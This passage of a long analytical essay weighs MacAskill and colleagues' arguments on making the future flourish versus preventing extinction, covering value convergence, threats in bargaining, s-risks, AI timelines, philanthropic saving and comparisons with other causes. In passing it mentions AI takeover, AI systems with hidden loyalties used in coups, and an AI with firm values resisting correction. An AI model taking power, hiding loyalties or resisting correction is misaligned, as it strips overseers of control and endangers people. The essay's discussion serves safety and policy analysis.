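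Only the fourth view makes a great future easy to achieve, and it too has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly offset by happy galaxies elsewhere, the total value would be zero, and adding one happy solar system could then raise it more than halfway to the maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this view implausible.

A reader who is unsure which view is right also has no agreed way to average them. Forethought gives an example with equal credence in three views. Two put a ceiling on value and rate the common-sense utopia at 0.8, while the third has no ceiling and rates it at almost zero. If all three agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, the utopia's average value is 0.53. If every surviving future were like that utopia, the 36-fold ratio would shrink to about 3.5.

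MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this way of averaging. When astronomers in the 1920s began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought, the method would have required cutting the weight of the unlimited view by a similar factor, which seems absurd. The methods they prefer give that view more influence. They avoid firm conclusions but show that the choice of method can reverse a decision. In their example, one option offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, and the other offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Some methods strongly favour the first option, and others the second.

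A low F can also sound bleaker than it is. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best feasible one might still be far better than today's world, and that its joys would be real.

### Whether people would aim for the best

People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether future people would similarly work out what is best and then aim for it.

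Some researchers see present agreement as weak evidence that people will agree in the future. People with very different values all want health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Once technology has supplied both, people will have to choose between the goals themselves. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Small differences in their views could grow as they do more, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions end up far apart after a hundred miles.

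Past moral progress is weak evidence too, since people judge it by the values it produced. Much of it also happened because mistreated groups organised and protested, and chickens, people who do not yet exist, and digital minds trained to enjoy servitude can't do that.

Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but people might not want advice that threatens their interests or identity. People with great wealth might run out of things to want except the good of others, but some could keep wanting more for themselves, such as galaxies to collect. Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, while their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn perhaps $800 billion a year.

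These doubts rest on an argument about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them feel little urge to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who decided that only pleasure matters could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best.

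OscarD was more hopeful in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's own summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025). OscarD suggested that as people become richer and fewer suffer childhood abuse, they may have more capacity to think about ethics, and a few people who seek moral truth could gradually persuade the rest. Moorhouse replied that the very rich still have many other ways to spend their time, and that the ideas that spread best may not be the true ones. OscarD accepted this but thought true ideas would eventually prevail unless being true made them less likely to spread. That would take time, and an early lock-in could stop the process before it finished.

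If people's values don't converge, each person might conclude that the best way to improve the future is to seize as much power as possible. In response, Forethought roughly estimates that someone with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime, and gain about a millionth of what total control would be worth to them. If values do converge, the future is worth much more, and one person could plausibly do more good than that by slightly improving S or F. So even someone who is unsure whether values will converge should act mainly as though convergence were possible.

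### Bargains and threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely way to reach a great future is for some people to have the right values and trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Advanced AI could make it easy to find such agreements and could make them impossible to break.

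Trade works less well between groups that each want as many resources as possible for different purposes, because each wants to keep whatever it could offer the other. It also works badly when a few people hold all the power. OscarD noted that a small group picked at random has the same expected share of people with good values as a large one, but the actual share varies more. The small group is more likely to contain either nobody with good values or unusually many such people. If giving people with good values 10% of the power is less than ten times as good as giving them 1%, this extra variation lowers the expected value of the future. MacAskill confirmed that this was the argument he had in mind.

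The most serious weakness of trade is that bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose out to those who do. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not studied the problem closely. There is little public writing on it, partly because publishing research could inspire threats.

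These arguments have both raised and lowered MacAskill's estimate of F. He once put it below 1%, raised it to about 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, and then lowered it to 5–10%. If F is 5% and S is still 80%, the ratio rises from 36 to 76.

Another critic, commenting in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, accepted that the best future is a narrow target, but argued that this is a reason to stop aiming at it. If society will probably miss it anyway, it may do better to improve its institutions and moral thinking, and settle for a very good future that is easier to reach. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because MacAskill also warns against committing to any particular vision of the best future. He instead recommends what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still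 steer towards whatever proves best.

An alignment researcher commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* doubted that any of this should change what people do now. The researcher argued that people need to solve alignment and make sure that the resulting AI is controlled by well-intentioned people, who can then reflect for as long as they like. MacAskill replied that the questions do matter, but called the work exploratory. The objection assumes that those in charge would choose to reflect. Keeping power out of the wrong hands is also already one of the main kinds of work on flourishing that MacAskill recommends.

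### Whether extinction should still come first

By 2026 many longtermists had moved towards MacAskill's position, though not all of them were sure why. In May, Michelle Hutchinson asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026). She recalled that ten years earlier, people who cared about the very long run mostly worked on preventing events that could kill everyone, whereas now they often worked on extreme concentration of power.

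She defends the older priority by arguing that extinction is the one outcome whose effects plainly last, while most other effects fade, often within years. She accepts that advanced AI could help a regime survive indefinitely, but notes that rapid technological change might also topple such a regime.

Hutchinson also found some good reasons for the change. AI systems have turned out to understand human goals fairly well, so a takeover by something utterly alien seems less likely. Progress has been slow enough for ambitious people to plan how to use superintelligence, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. American politics has become less favourable to AI safety laws and to limits on executive power. Other explanations, such as the wider appeal of a campaign against concentrated power, have less to do with evidence. She was inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more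 priority than she used to, but worried that she was partly following the crowd.

MacAskill replied the next day that AI safety is mostly not about extinction. In his view, humans would probably survive an AI takeover, because keeping them alive would use a tiny part of the solar system's resources and only a few AIs would need to care a little. The AIs would settle space whether or not humans survived. He therefore put the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%. He thought that cluelessness lowers this second figure, but not enough to change his conclusion.

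The two probabilities can't be compared without knowing how large the "meaningful" changes are, because a 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as a 50% chance of losing 2%. The 50% also includes AI takeover, which counts in the S and F model as a failure to survive if the AIs create nothing of value. MacAskill's reply is a good argument against concentrating on literal extinction, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between preventing AI takeover and preventing human tyranny.

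Commenters also challenged the low figure for extinction. One thought AI takeover would probably kill everyone, and another, Linch, expected a takeover to kill either less than 5% of people or more than 95%. A third asked about mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and weapons not yet invented.

Ben Millwood questioned the contrast central to Hutchinson's case. Preventing extinction now has an enormous long-run effect only if humanity is in a time of perils that will end, and people who expect it to end often cite space settlement as the reason. But the distances that would protect colonies from a shared disaster might also protect each colony's ideas and institutions from outside influence. Millwood conceded that one could still think survival will last and nothing else will, but that view needs a reason for treating them differently.

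As evidence that priorities had shifted, MacAskill reported a small survey of people at a summit on existential security in February 2026. He asked them to rank areas of work for a highly capable person who could be productive in any of them. They ranked the areas as follows:

1. Concentration of human power through AI
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
3. AI's effect on reasoning and coordination, tied with governance after AGI
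5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade, or cooperation between agents who cannot communicate
9. Space governance

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond may have been unrepresentative. The question was about where one more person would do the most good, so the answers reflect how crowded each field is as well as how much it matters. MacAskill believes that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentration of power. A respondent who agreed could rank work on concentration of power first and still consider misaligned AI the greater danger.

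The choice of guests also matters. A critic commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers the same summit, said that the organisers had drawn heavily on people with similar beliefs and that widely read memos had promoted human takeover as a priority. Someone conceded in reply that some people had read the memos before taking the survey, but doubted that the memos had influenced the answers much.

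### Futures full of suffering

Some futures could be much worse than extinction. Risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, which researchers call s-risks, might come from the mass mistreatment of digital minds or from threats that someone carries out. In the model, these risks lower F but don't change S, because civilisation survives.

The 5–10% estimate leaves out these risks, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "a big caveat". How much this matters depends on the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, which MacAskill tentatively puts at 4 to 10. If F would be 10% without s-risks, adding a 1% chance of a future with as much suffering as the best future has happiness lowers F by about one percentage point at equal weights. At a weight of 4, F falls by about four points, and at a weight of 10 it falls to about zero.

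If F is zero, preventing extinction does nothing for the long-run future, and if F is negative, it makes the long-run future worse. Forethought assumes that F is positive. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), an earlier debate about survival and flourishing, one participant agreed that the future looked positive "but not robustly so", and thought improving it was the safer aim. Another thought effective altruists should focus on preventing suffering, since most people already want humanity to continue.

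MacAskill accepts that s-risks might be the top priority for people with certain values. He currently thinks that pursuing very good futures is generally more important, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate harm and because s-risks are hard to reduce. He says many s-risk specialists have concluded that they are clueless about how to help.

Concern about suffering can also be a reason to prevent AI takeover. A commenter suggested that concern about s-risks might explain why longtermists had shifted their focus away from extinction. Hutchinson replied that the strongest arguments for such risks seemed to her to involve misaligned AI more than humans holding power. Someone who shares her view has a reason to work on alignment even if they doubt that human survival is good on balance.

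## Judging whether early work can succeed and what can wait

Work on an enormous problem can still be a poor use of money this year. Perhaps nobody knows how to make progress on it, or AI systems may soon do the same work better and more cheaply. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, a donor who pays chemists to search for drugs by hand will help patients only until the AI arrives. Some people who expect superintelligence would leave almost every problem except alignment to aligned AI.

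### When waiting is a mistake

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Their test for finding the ones that can't comes down to three questions:

1. Will the problem arise before AI can help to solve it?
2. Will the chance to act close before then?
3. Would work done now change how people use later AI, for instance by making it available sooner or to more people?

A yes to any of these is a reason to start early.

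Opportunities to act can disappear for several reasons. Early rules set precedents, and the Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly sixty years with almost no changes. Negotiating treaties, replacing leaders and training officials take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of a vastly richer world to a 20% chance of owning all of it, but a country that has already won the race has no reason to make that deal.

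Work done now can also affect how useful AI is when people need it most. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models. A government that changed its procurement rules in advance might get good advice from AI a few months earlier, which could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion.

The test is rather easy to pass, because someone can claim that almost any project sets a precedent, so a funder should also ask how much of the benefit would be lost if the work began two years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technologies that alter people's preferences, though they would like a few people to become experts in these areas.

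### Three projects

Work to prevent AI-assisted seizures of power does well on all three questions. People who already run a government or a company could take over a country with only moderately capable AI, so this danger probably comes before the danger of AI seizing power for itself. After such a takeover, nobody else could use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the new rulers would control it. People will also find it harder to agree on safeguards as it becomes clearer who would gain from not having them.

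Much could be done to stop a small group from using AI to take power. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes three ways this could happen: through systems loyal to a leader instead of an institution, systems with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to tools for strategy, hacking or weapons design. AI companies could train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, test them for hidden loyalties, and limit what even senior executives can do with them. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers. But these rules would be hard to enforce, since the people they would restrain are often the ones who would have to adopt them. Some measures could also backfire. MacAskill suggests speeding up AI development in democracies so that autocracies don't dominate, but acknowledges that such steps could feed an arms race.

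Rules for resources in space are a harder case, because the problem arises late. MacAskill thinks only a few years may pass between leaders realising that large-scale settlement is coming and the settlement itself, and by then they could have superintelligent advisers. The case for starting now depends on having an early chance to shape the rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the existing treaty doesn't make clear which private uses of resources it forbids. Without better rules, whoever takes the resources first may keep them. A new treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and MacAskill thinks such a clause could pass without much opposition because so few people care about the issue.

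That lack of interest also makes the clause fragile. A country that signs it because it seems irrelevant may abandon it once the resources are within reach. A treaty written now could also be worse than one later advisers would draft.

MacAskill proposes explicitly temporary commitments, which lapse unless the parties renew them, to avoid fixing a bad rule in place. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Twenty years could be far too long a term during an intelligence explosion, so he suggests a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

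Work on the values of AI systems is urgent because companies are already choosing those values. MacAskill distinguishes value-alignment, where an AI wants to do good, from corrigibility, where it lets people correct it, and from control, where it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. He thinks value-alignment deserves more weight than someone who cared only about preventing an AI takeover would give it. An AI adviser with good character might talk a leader out of a selfish plan, and an AI that took over but cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth.

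In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill contrasted a hammer, which does whatever its user wants, with an AI that has entirely its own goals. He thinks the interesting question is where AI should fall between these extremes. Developers cannot avoid this question. If they instruct an AI to obey both the US Constitution and the president, for example, they must decide what it should do when the two conflict and how sure it must be before it refuses an order.

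The main difficulty is that an AI with firm values may resist correction if those values are wrong. MacAskill would rather give AI a good way of reasoning about ethics than a fixed moral view, because an AI could use even a slightly flawed method to correct that method's flaws, but would tend to keep a slightly flawed view. He doubts that companies will do this, since they want predictable and uncontroversial products. Developers also can't be sure how much of what they learn from today's models will apply to superintelligence.

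### The wider list of proposals

MacAskill's essay covers many other projects. The table gives examples.

| Aim | What someone could do now |
|---|---|
| Share control of superintelligence | Design a multilateral AI project, or help US allies build chip factories and data centres that give them bargaining power |
| Slow the intelligence explosion | Require safety tests for AI that does AI research, or negotiate yearly limits on new chips and power stations |
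| Treat digital beings well | Work out which welfare, economic and political rights they should have |
| Make better collective decisions | Persuade new institutions to use better voting methods than choosing a single candidate |
| Prevent catastrophes short of extinction | Reduce the risk of wars and pandemics that could destroy democracies |
| Improve human reasoning | Build AI for fact-checking, forecasting and policy advice, and rate models on whether they help users form accurate beliefs |
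| Put responsible people in charge | Organise AI researchers to refuse work at reckless companies, or investigate misconduct |

He expects many of these ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful, and some of them conflict. One way to slow the intelligence explosion is to give a single country or project a large enough lead that it can pause, but that concentrates power. Giving AIs more rights could reduce their incentive to rebel, but too many too soon could make it easier for them to gain control.

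### Why progress may be hard or easy

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell write that if the case for improving the future fails, it probably fails on tractability, about which they have several reasons for pessimism.

Warning people of a deadly danger can be enough to make them act, because they already want to survive. People working on flourishing have to persuade others to care first, and some will resist. The owners of AI systems, for instance, would lose money if those systems had a right to wages. One organisation can also do less on its own to promote flourishing than to prevent deadly dangers. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but it can't rewrite space law.

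Another objection is that the work will come too late. AI safety took many years to grow into a field, and MacAskill and Trammell say newer fields look more promising if AGI is at least three years away. This objection became stronger in November 2026, when the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027.

For problems that arise late in an intelligence explosion, the opposite worry is that the work will come too early. AI systems will do much of the work on such problems, early efforts may prove irrelevant, and their effects are hard to predict. MacAskill and Trammell accept that this often calls for a large discount, but they argue that the expected value can be very high even after a 90% discount. A discount of that size changes a decision only if the project was less than ten times as good as the alternative before the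 discount. But the 90% figure is only illustrative. If superintelligent AI systems are going to redraft every space treaty in a month, drafting done today might deserve a discount of 99.9%.

**Logarithmic returns.** One of their arguments for optimism is that tractability varies less between problems than scale or neglectedness does. The argument depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. The table compares an ordinary problem, with an assumed share of 10%, with easier and harder ones.

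| Share of the problem solved by each doubling | Resources needed to solve 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.07 times the present amount |
| 10% | 2 times |
| 1% | About 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | About 10^30 times |

A single doubling would solve a problem in the top row, and large, neglected problems that easy must be rare. A problem in the bottom row is hopeless. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that the tractability of problems that seem at all tractable usually varies by a factor of about a hundred. They think hopeless problems tend to be either impossible in theory, like building a perpetual motion machine, or ones that nobody has any idea how to approach.

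The argument's strength depends on its assumption about returns. Many of the proposed projects depend on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a treaty includes a clause, so doubling the effort may achieve nothing until there is enough to change the outcome. The scale also has no negative values for work that makes the problem worse, such as a project that accidentally makes coups easier.

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that an unexplored problem can't have very low tractability in expectation. If there is a 10% chance that it is as tractable as preventing AI takeover, its expected tractability is at least a tenth of that of preventing takeover, provided that work on it does no harm in the other cases. This is a good reason to put a little work into finding out how tractable the problem is, but a much weaker reason to commit a lot of resources before anyone has done so.

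### Multiplying the estimates

MacAskill and Trammell roughly estimate the value of improving the future (flourishing, F) relative to making sure there is one (surviving, S). They think the shortfall in flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk to survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that an extra dollar spent on flourishing is between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as one spent on survival. The table shows how the result changes with the estimate of scale.

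| Relative scale of the flourishing problem | 10 times as neglected, 100 times less tractable | Neglectedness and tractability cancel out | 100 times as neglected, 10 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (their overall estimate) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 36 (S at 80%, F at 10%) | 3.6 | 36 | 360 |
| 1.9 (S at 65%, F at 50%) | 0.19 | 1.9 | 19 |

Anyone who believed the top row would move nearly all longtermist money to flourishing, at least until that work became much less neglected. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that the two problems are at least "in the same ballpark". Elsewhere in the series, MacAskill explains that doubts about tractability stop him from confidently ranking flourishing higher.

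The case in the last column is less likely than it looks, because the main reason flourishing is neglected, that few people care about it, also makes it hard to work on. How neglected it looks also depends on what counts as work on flourishing. Governments and charities spend large sums on courts, elections and human rights, and counting even part of that would make flourishing look much less neglected.

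The tractability estimate fits poorly with logarithmic returns. If doubling resources solved 10% of the survival problem, and flourishing were 100 times less tractable, a doubling would solve only 0.1% of the flourishing problem. By MacAskill and Trammell's reasoning, work on flourishing would then be close to hopeless. If flourishing is only ten times less tractable, their estimates favour it even more strongly, which makes their modest conclusion harder to explain. Their tractability estimate may already include the discount for early work. If it doesn't, a 90% discount would divide every figure in the table by ten.

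The conclusion about the ballpark is reasonable, but it is based on distrust of the numbers rather than on the numbers themselves. A funder can do better by estimating the effect of a particular project. Preventing coups and writing space law both count as work on flourishing, but the difference in tractability between them may be larger than the average difference between work on flourishing and work on survival.

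### The record of AI safety

The history of AI safety is the evidence that most impresses MacAskill and Trammell. A decade before they wrote, someone worried about AI takeover could work for or give to almost nobody except two small research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MacAskill and Trammell were very sceptical at the time that the field could make progress. By 2025 it had dozens of organisations.

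Part of the change came from working on what MacAskill and Trammell call "baby" versions of the problem. Nobody could study a superintelligence, but researchers could use existing models to develop methods such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. This research also trained people who will be available when more dangerous systems arrive. MacAskill and Trammell think the same approach could work elsewhere. For instance, disputes over mining asteroids are a small version of the question of who should own other star systems.

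This history shows that a speculative field can learn to use money and talent well. It is weaker evidence that the work has made a catastrophe less likely, since organisations and researchers are inputs to that work. The field was also lucky that machine learning advanced in a way that gave it real systems to study. MacAskill and Trammell compare flourishing with AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics, two fields they already knew had grown. To estimate how often speculative fields succeed, one would also have to count those that failed.

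Critics say that AI safety work also sped up the technology it was meant to make safe. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned about alignment helped to develop the method, and OpenAI, which effective altruists had helped to fund, then used it to make ChatGPT. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably tend to make it more useful, which increases sales and gives companies more money to develop the next model.

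Defenders can reply that companies would have found such methods anyway, and that models which ignored instructions would have been worse. Both points are plausible, but neither shows that the net effect was good. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the problem continues because effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. People who copy the AI safety model in other fields are likely to face the same temptation, because the organisations with the most power to adopt their ideas will often be the ones they most need to restrain.

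### Which years to prepare for

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether effort counts most if advanced AI arrives very soon. People who expect it soon often argue that it does, because fewer people will be working on the problem and the danger of takeover will be greater. MacAskill and Taylor compare how much good the same person or donor could do, which they call leverage, if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each scenario is.

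The leverage of work against AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The leverage of work to improve that future is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Each kind of work is therefore more valuable the better the world handles the other problem.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on success in the rows above it. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

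| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't gain control of nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
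| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

(Taylor's published total for 2045 is 14%, but her four probabilities multiply to 16%.)

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The 2027 scenario scores lower mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to take power. In the 2045 scenario, the main reason for the lower score is that China is more likely to lead in AI by then, and MacAskill and Taylor think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese leadership. They admit that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had done the exercise on another day.

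Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on the shortest timelines, when skilled people will be scarce. Funders should plan for timelines closer to 2035, because organisations need time to grow before they can spend large sums well. People working to improve the future should tentatively plan for 2045, because a takeover is less likely to wipe out what they achieve on that timeline. A programme for high school students would have little time to produce results if AI automates research in 2027.

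MacAskill and Taylor also give a reason to think early influence matters. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading AI companies, which makes those companies more likely to adopt their ideas. This influence would probably shrink if governments took over AI development or if development moved to China. Williams objects to the same ties, and whether they are an asset depends on whether people in AI safety are influencing the companies or the companies are influencing them.

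A funder has to consider how likely each scenario is as well as how much leverage it offers. If 2027 is three times as likely as 2035, money should go mainly towards preparing for 2027 unless it would do more than three times as much good in 2035. The forecasts of November 2026 therefore matter more for this choice than a 30–50% difference in an uncertain estimate. But not everyone should do the same work. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* recommends that staff at leading AI companies concentrate on very short timelines and high school students on longer ones, even if they agree about the odds.

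### Spending now or saving for AI labour

If AI systems can soon do the work of researchers and charity staff, a donor might do more good by waiting to hire those systems. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), MacAskill and Taylor explain why spending charitable money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion could be valuable, and why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving over to others.

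MacAskill and Tom Davidson had set out the case for waiting earlier that year in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They argue that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow a great deal, plausibly 10-fold to 100-fold. Charities now struggle to grow because hiring good people is slow, but they could run as many copies of a capable AI as they could pay for. Donors could direct this labour to neglected work such as defences against engineered pathogens. MacAskill and Davidson conclude that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion rather than before it.

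*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, argues that a large donor should give away 30–50% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. It reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested 5%. One reason to give more now is that other donors have also invested in AI. If a donor could provide half of all funding by giving $1 billion this year, but waits until that money grows to $10 billion, other donors' AI shares will have grown too. The $10 billion might then be only 1% of total funding of $1 trillion a year.

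The logarithmic returns that MacAskill and Trammell assume support Manifund's view here. On that assumption, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to everyone's total spending, so waiting is better only if a donor's money grows faster than everyone else's. Cheap AI labour doesn't change this by itself, because it lets every donor buy more. Saving could still be better if AI made the problems easier to solve, or if other donors were slow to use AI labour. MacAskill and Davidson expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for those who adapt faster than large institutions.

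Manifund also argues that new organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and that donors learn to give well by giving. MacAskill shares part of this worry. He says his argument might fail if charities can learn to grow only through slow real-world experience that no amount of AI labour could speed up. He also favours spending now on anything that would help donors give more effectively later. Manifund thinks most ordinary grants to new organisations already have this effect.

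Saving also has risks. The money cannot help prevent a catastrophe that happens before the donor spends it. A commenter on Manifund's reply doubted that such high returns are easy to get. Donors' values may also change while they wait, so MacAskill and Davidson discuss giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. Investing in AI companies also gives donors a financial interest in rapid AI development, which could make them reluctant to support a slowdown.

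MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, the blogger jefftk had already decided to give more sooner, because Anthropic's employees may soon donate very large sums, which would make other people's money less important. According to *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, some grantmakers were raising their spending in 2026 to make the jump to much larger budgets less abrupt.

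For a large donor who thinks AI may automate research in 2027, spending 5% by the end of 2029 seems too little. Much of the work on preventing coups has to happen before the intelligence explosion, and the money saved for later will be worth little if that work fails. Keeping a substantial reserve to pay for AI labour still makes sense, because nobody yet knows how much useful work it will do.

### Signs that a project is failing

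A funder who expects many early projects to fail should decide in advance what failure would look like for each one, since the signs will differ.

| Project | Evidence of progress | Reason to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI-assisted seizures of power | Outside testers confirm that a company's own executives cannot get around the safeguards | Companies publish principles that leave their leaders free to act, or the safeguards give one group more control |
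| Rules for resources in space | Negotiators add a renewable limit on claims to a draft treaty | The negotiations end without one, or a leading power ignores the rules |
| Values of AI systems | The intended values hold up in unfamiliar situations and in newer models | Each new model loses them, or the models become harder to correct |

Attention is easy to mistake for progress. Forethought reports that its research helped persuade 80,000 Hours to rank extreme concentration of power as the second most important problem, and that it advises staff at leading AI companies. These are good signs that people are listening, but a coup becomes harder only when someone changes how an army or a company controls its AI. If the people running a project have won attention for several years but cannot name a decision they have changed, their funder should ask for a different plan.

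Progress in AI can also make a project pointless. A research group should regularly give its questions to the newest models, and move to other work if the models can match its results in an afternoon. Slow work, such as building trust between governments, may then be a better use of people's time than writing reports.

Donors who save for later can end up never deciding that it is time to spend. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. A donor could commit to start spending the reserve at that point, and name someone else who can release the money if the donor doesn't.

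## Comparing AI preparation with other causes

A donor who has found a promising AI project still has to ask what the same money would do elsewhere. Advanced AI can affect the answer in two ways, which people often confuse. It can undercut another cause by making work on that cause achieve less. Or the work can achieve as much as before but be outweighed, because preparing for AI achieves more. For example, $1 million of bednets saves about 250 lives. If AI were about to eradicate malaria, the nets would save fewer. If a $1 million AI project saved 1,000 lives, the nets would still save 250, but the AI project would be the better use of the money.

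### Whether AI makes other work pointless

Researchers at Rethink Priorities had often heard people in effective altruism say that, with advanced AI coming soon, work on nearly any other cause was close to useless, including global health, animal welfare and nuclear risk. They examined three versions of this argument and rejected each as a general rule.

The most common argument for prioritizing AI preparation over other causes, that aligned superintelligence will solve the other problems anyway, ignores the good people can do in the meantime. A bednet lasts only about three years, so most of its benefit comes before AI is likely to have eradicated malaria. Politics and commerce can also keep inventions from reaching people. Excellent HIV treatments already exist, but the United States has cut much of the support for delivering them, and by one estimate, political failures of this kind will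 cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

Factory farming is harder for AI to solve, because an AI aligned with what most people want today might make it more efficient instead. The researchers also argued that factories for lab-grown meat would take years to build. A critic replied that AI could design better processes and that investors could build many plants at once. Hayley Clatterbuck, answering for the researchers, agreed that building capacity was not a significant bottleneck. She now bases the argument on social and legal barriers, though she adds that very cheap substitutes might change the culture quickly.

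The researchers suggest asking how much of a problem invention alone could solve, and whether anyone will use AI to make it worse. Nobody profits from making malaria resistant to drugs, but meat companies will use AI to defend their business. By this test, AI weakens the case for seeking new malaria drugs more than the case for campaigning for animals.

On the second version, misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters unless people prevent that. The researchers point out that a nuclear war could also wipe out the gains from other work, yet few people would stop everything else to prevent one. Ord puts existential risk over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear weapons, a large difference, but one of degree. If there is a 10% chance that AI destroys everything, other work keeps about 90% of its expected value. Some of it may even gain value,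 because it could help prevent bad outcomes short of extinction, such as a vast expansion of factory farming.

According to the third version of the argument, AI may turn out well or badly, but it will change the world so much that people should save their resources and wait. But some facts, such as what makes chickens suffer, will probably stay the same. A field that stops work also loses its experts, who may be hard to replace when the time comes to act. And if unpredictability ruled out work on animals or health, it would rule out much current work on AI too. The researchers cite Bertrand Russell, who in 1951 expected the century to end in human extinction, barbarism or a world government with a monopoly on major weapons, unless something unforeseeable happened. Nuclear weapons led to none of these, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter.

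Their replies are convincing against the claim that other work is useless, but less so against the milder claim that AI removes 50–90% of its value. Clatterbuck accepts that AI can greatly reduce the expected value of many projects, but opposes applying one discount to all of them, because AI can also make a project more valuable. For instance, controls on the ingredients for biological weapons matter more once AI has made the knowledge easy to get.

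AI preparation may still outweigh the other causes. One critic thought it almost always did, which would make the debate about undercutting irrelevant. Clatterbuck doubts this holds in general and suggests that some large projects on factory farming or climate change could be exceptions. But the researchers did not set out to compare the causes, and doing so would require numerical estimates.

### The case from present lives alone

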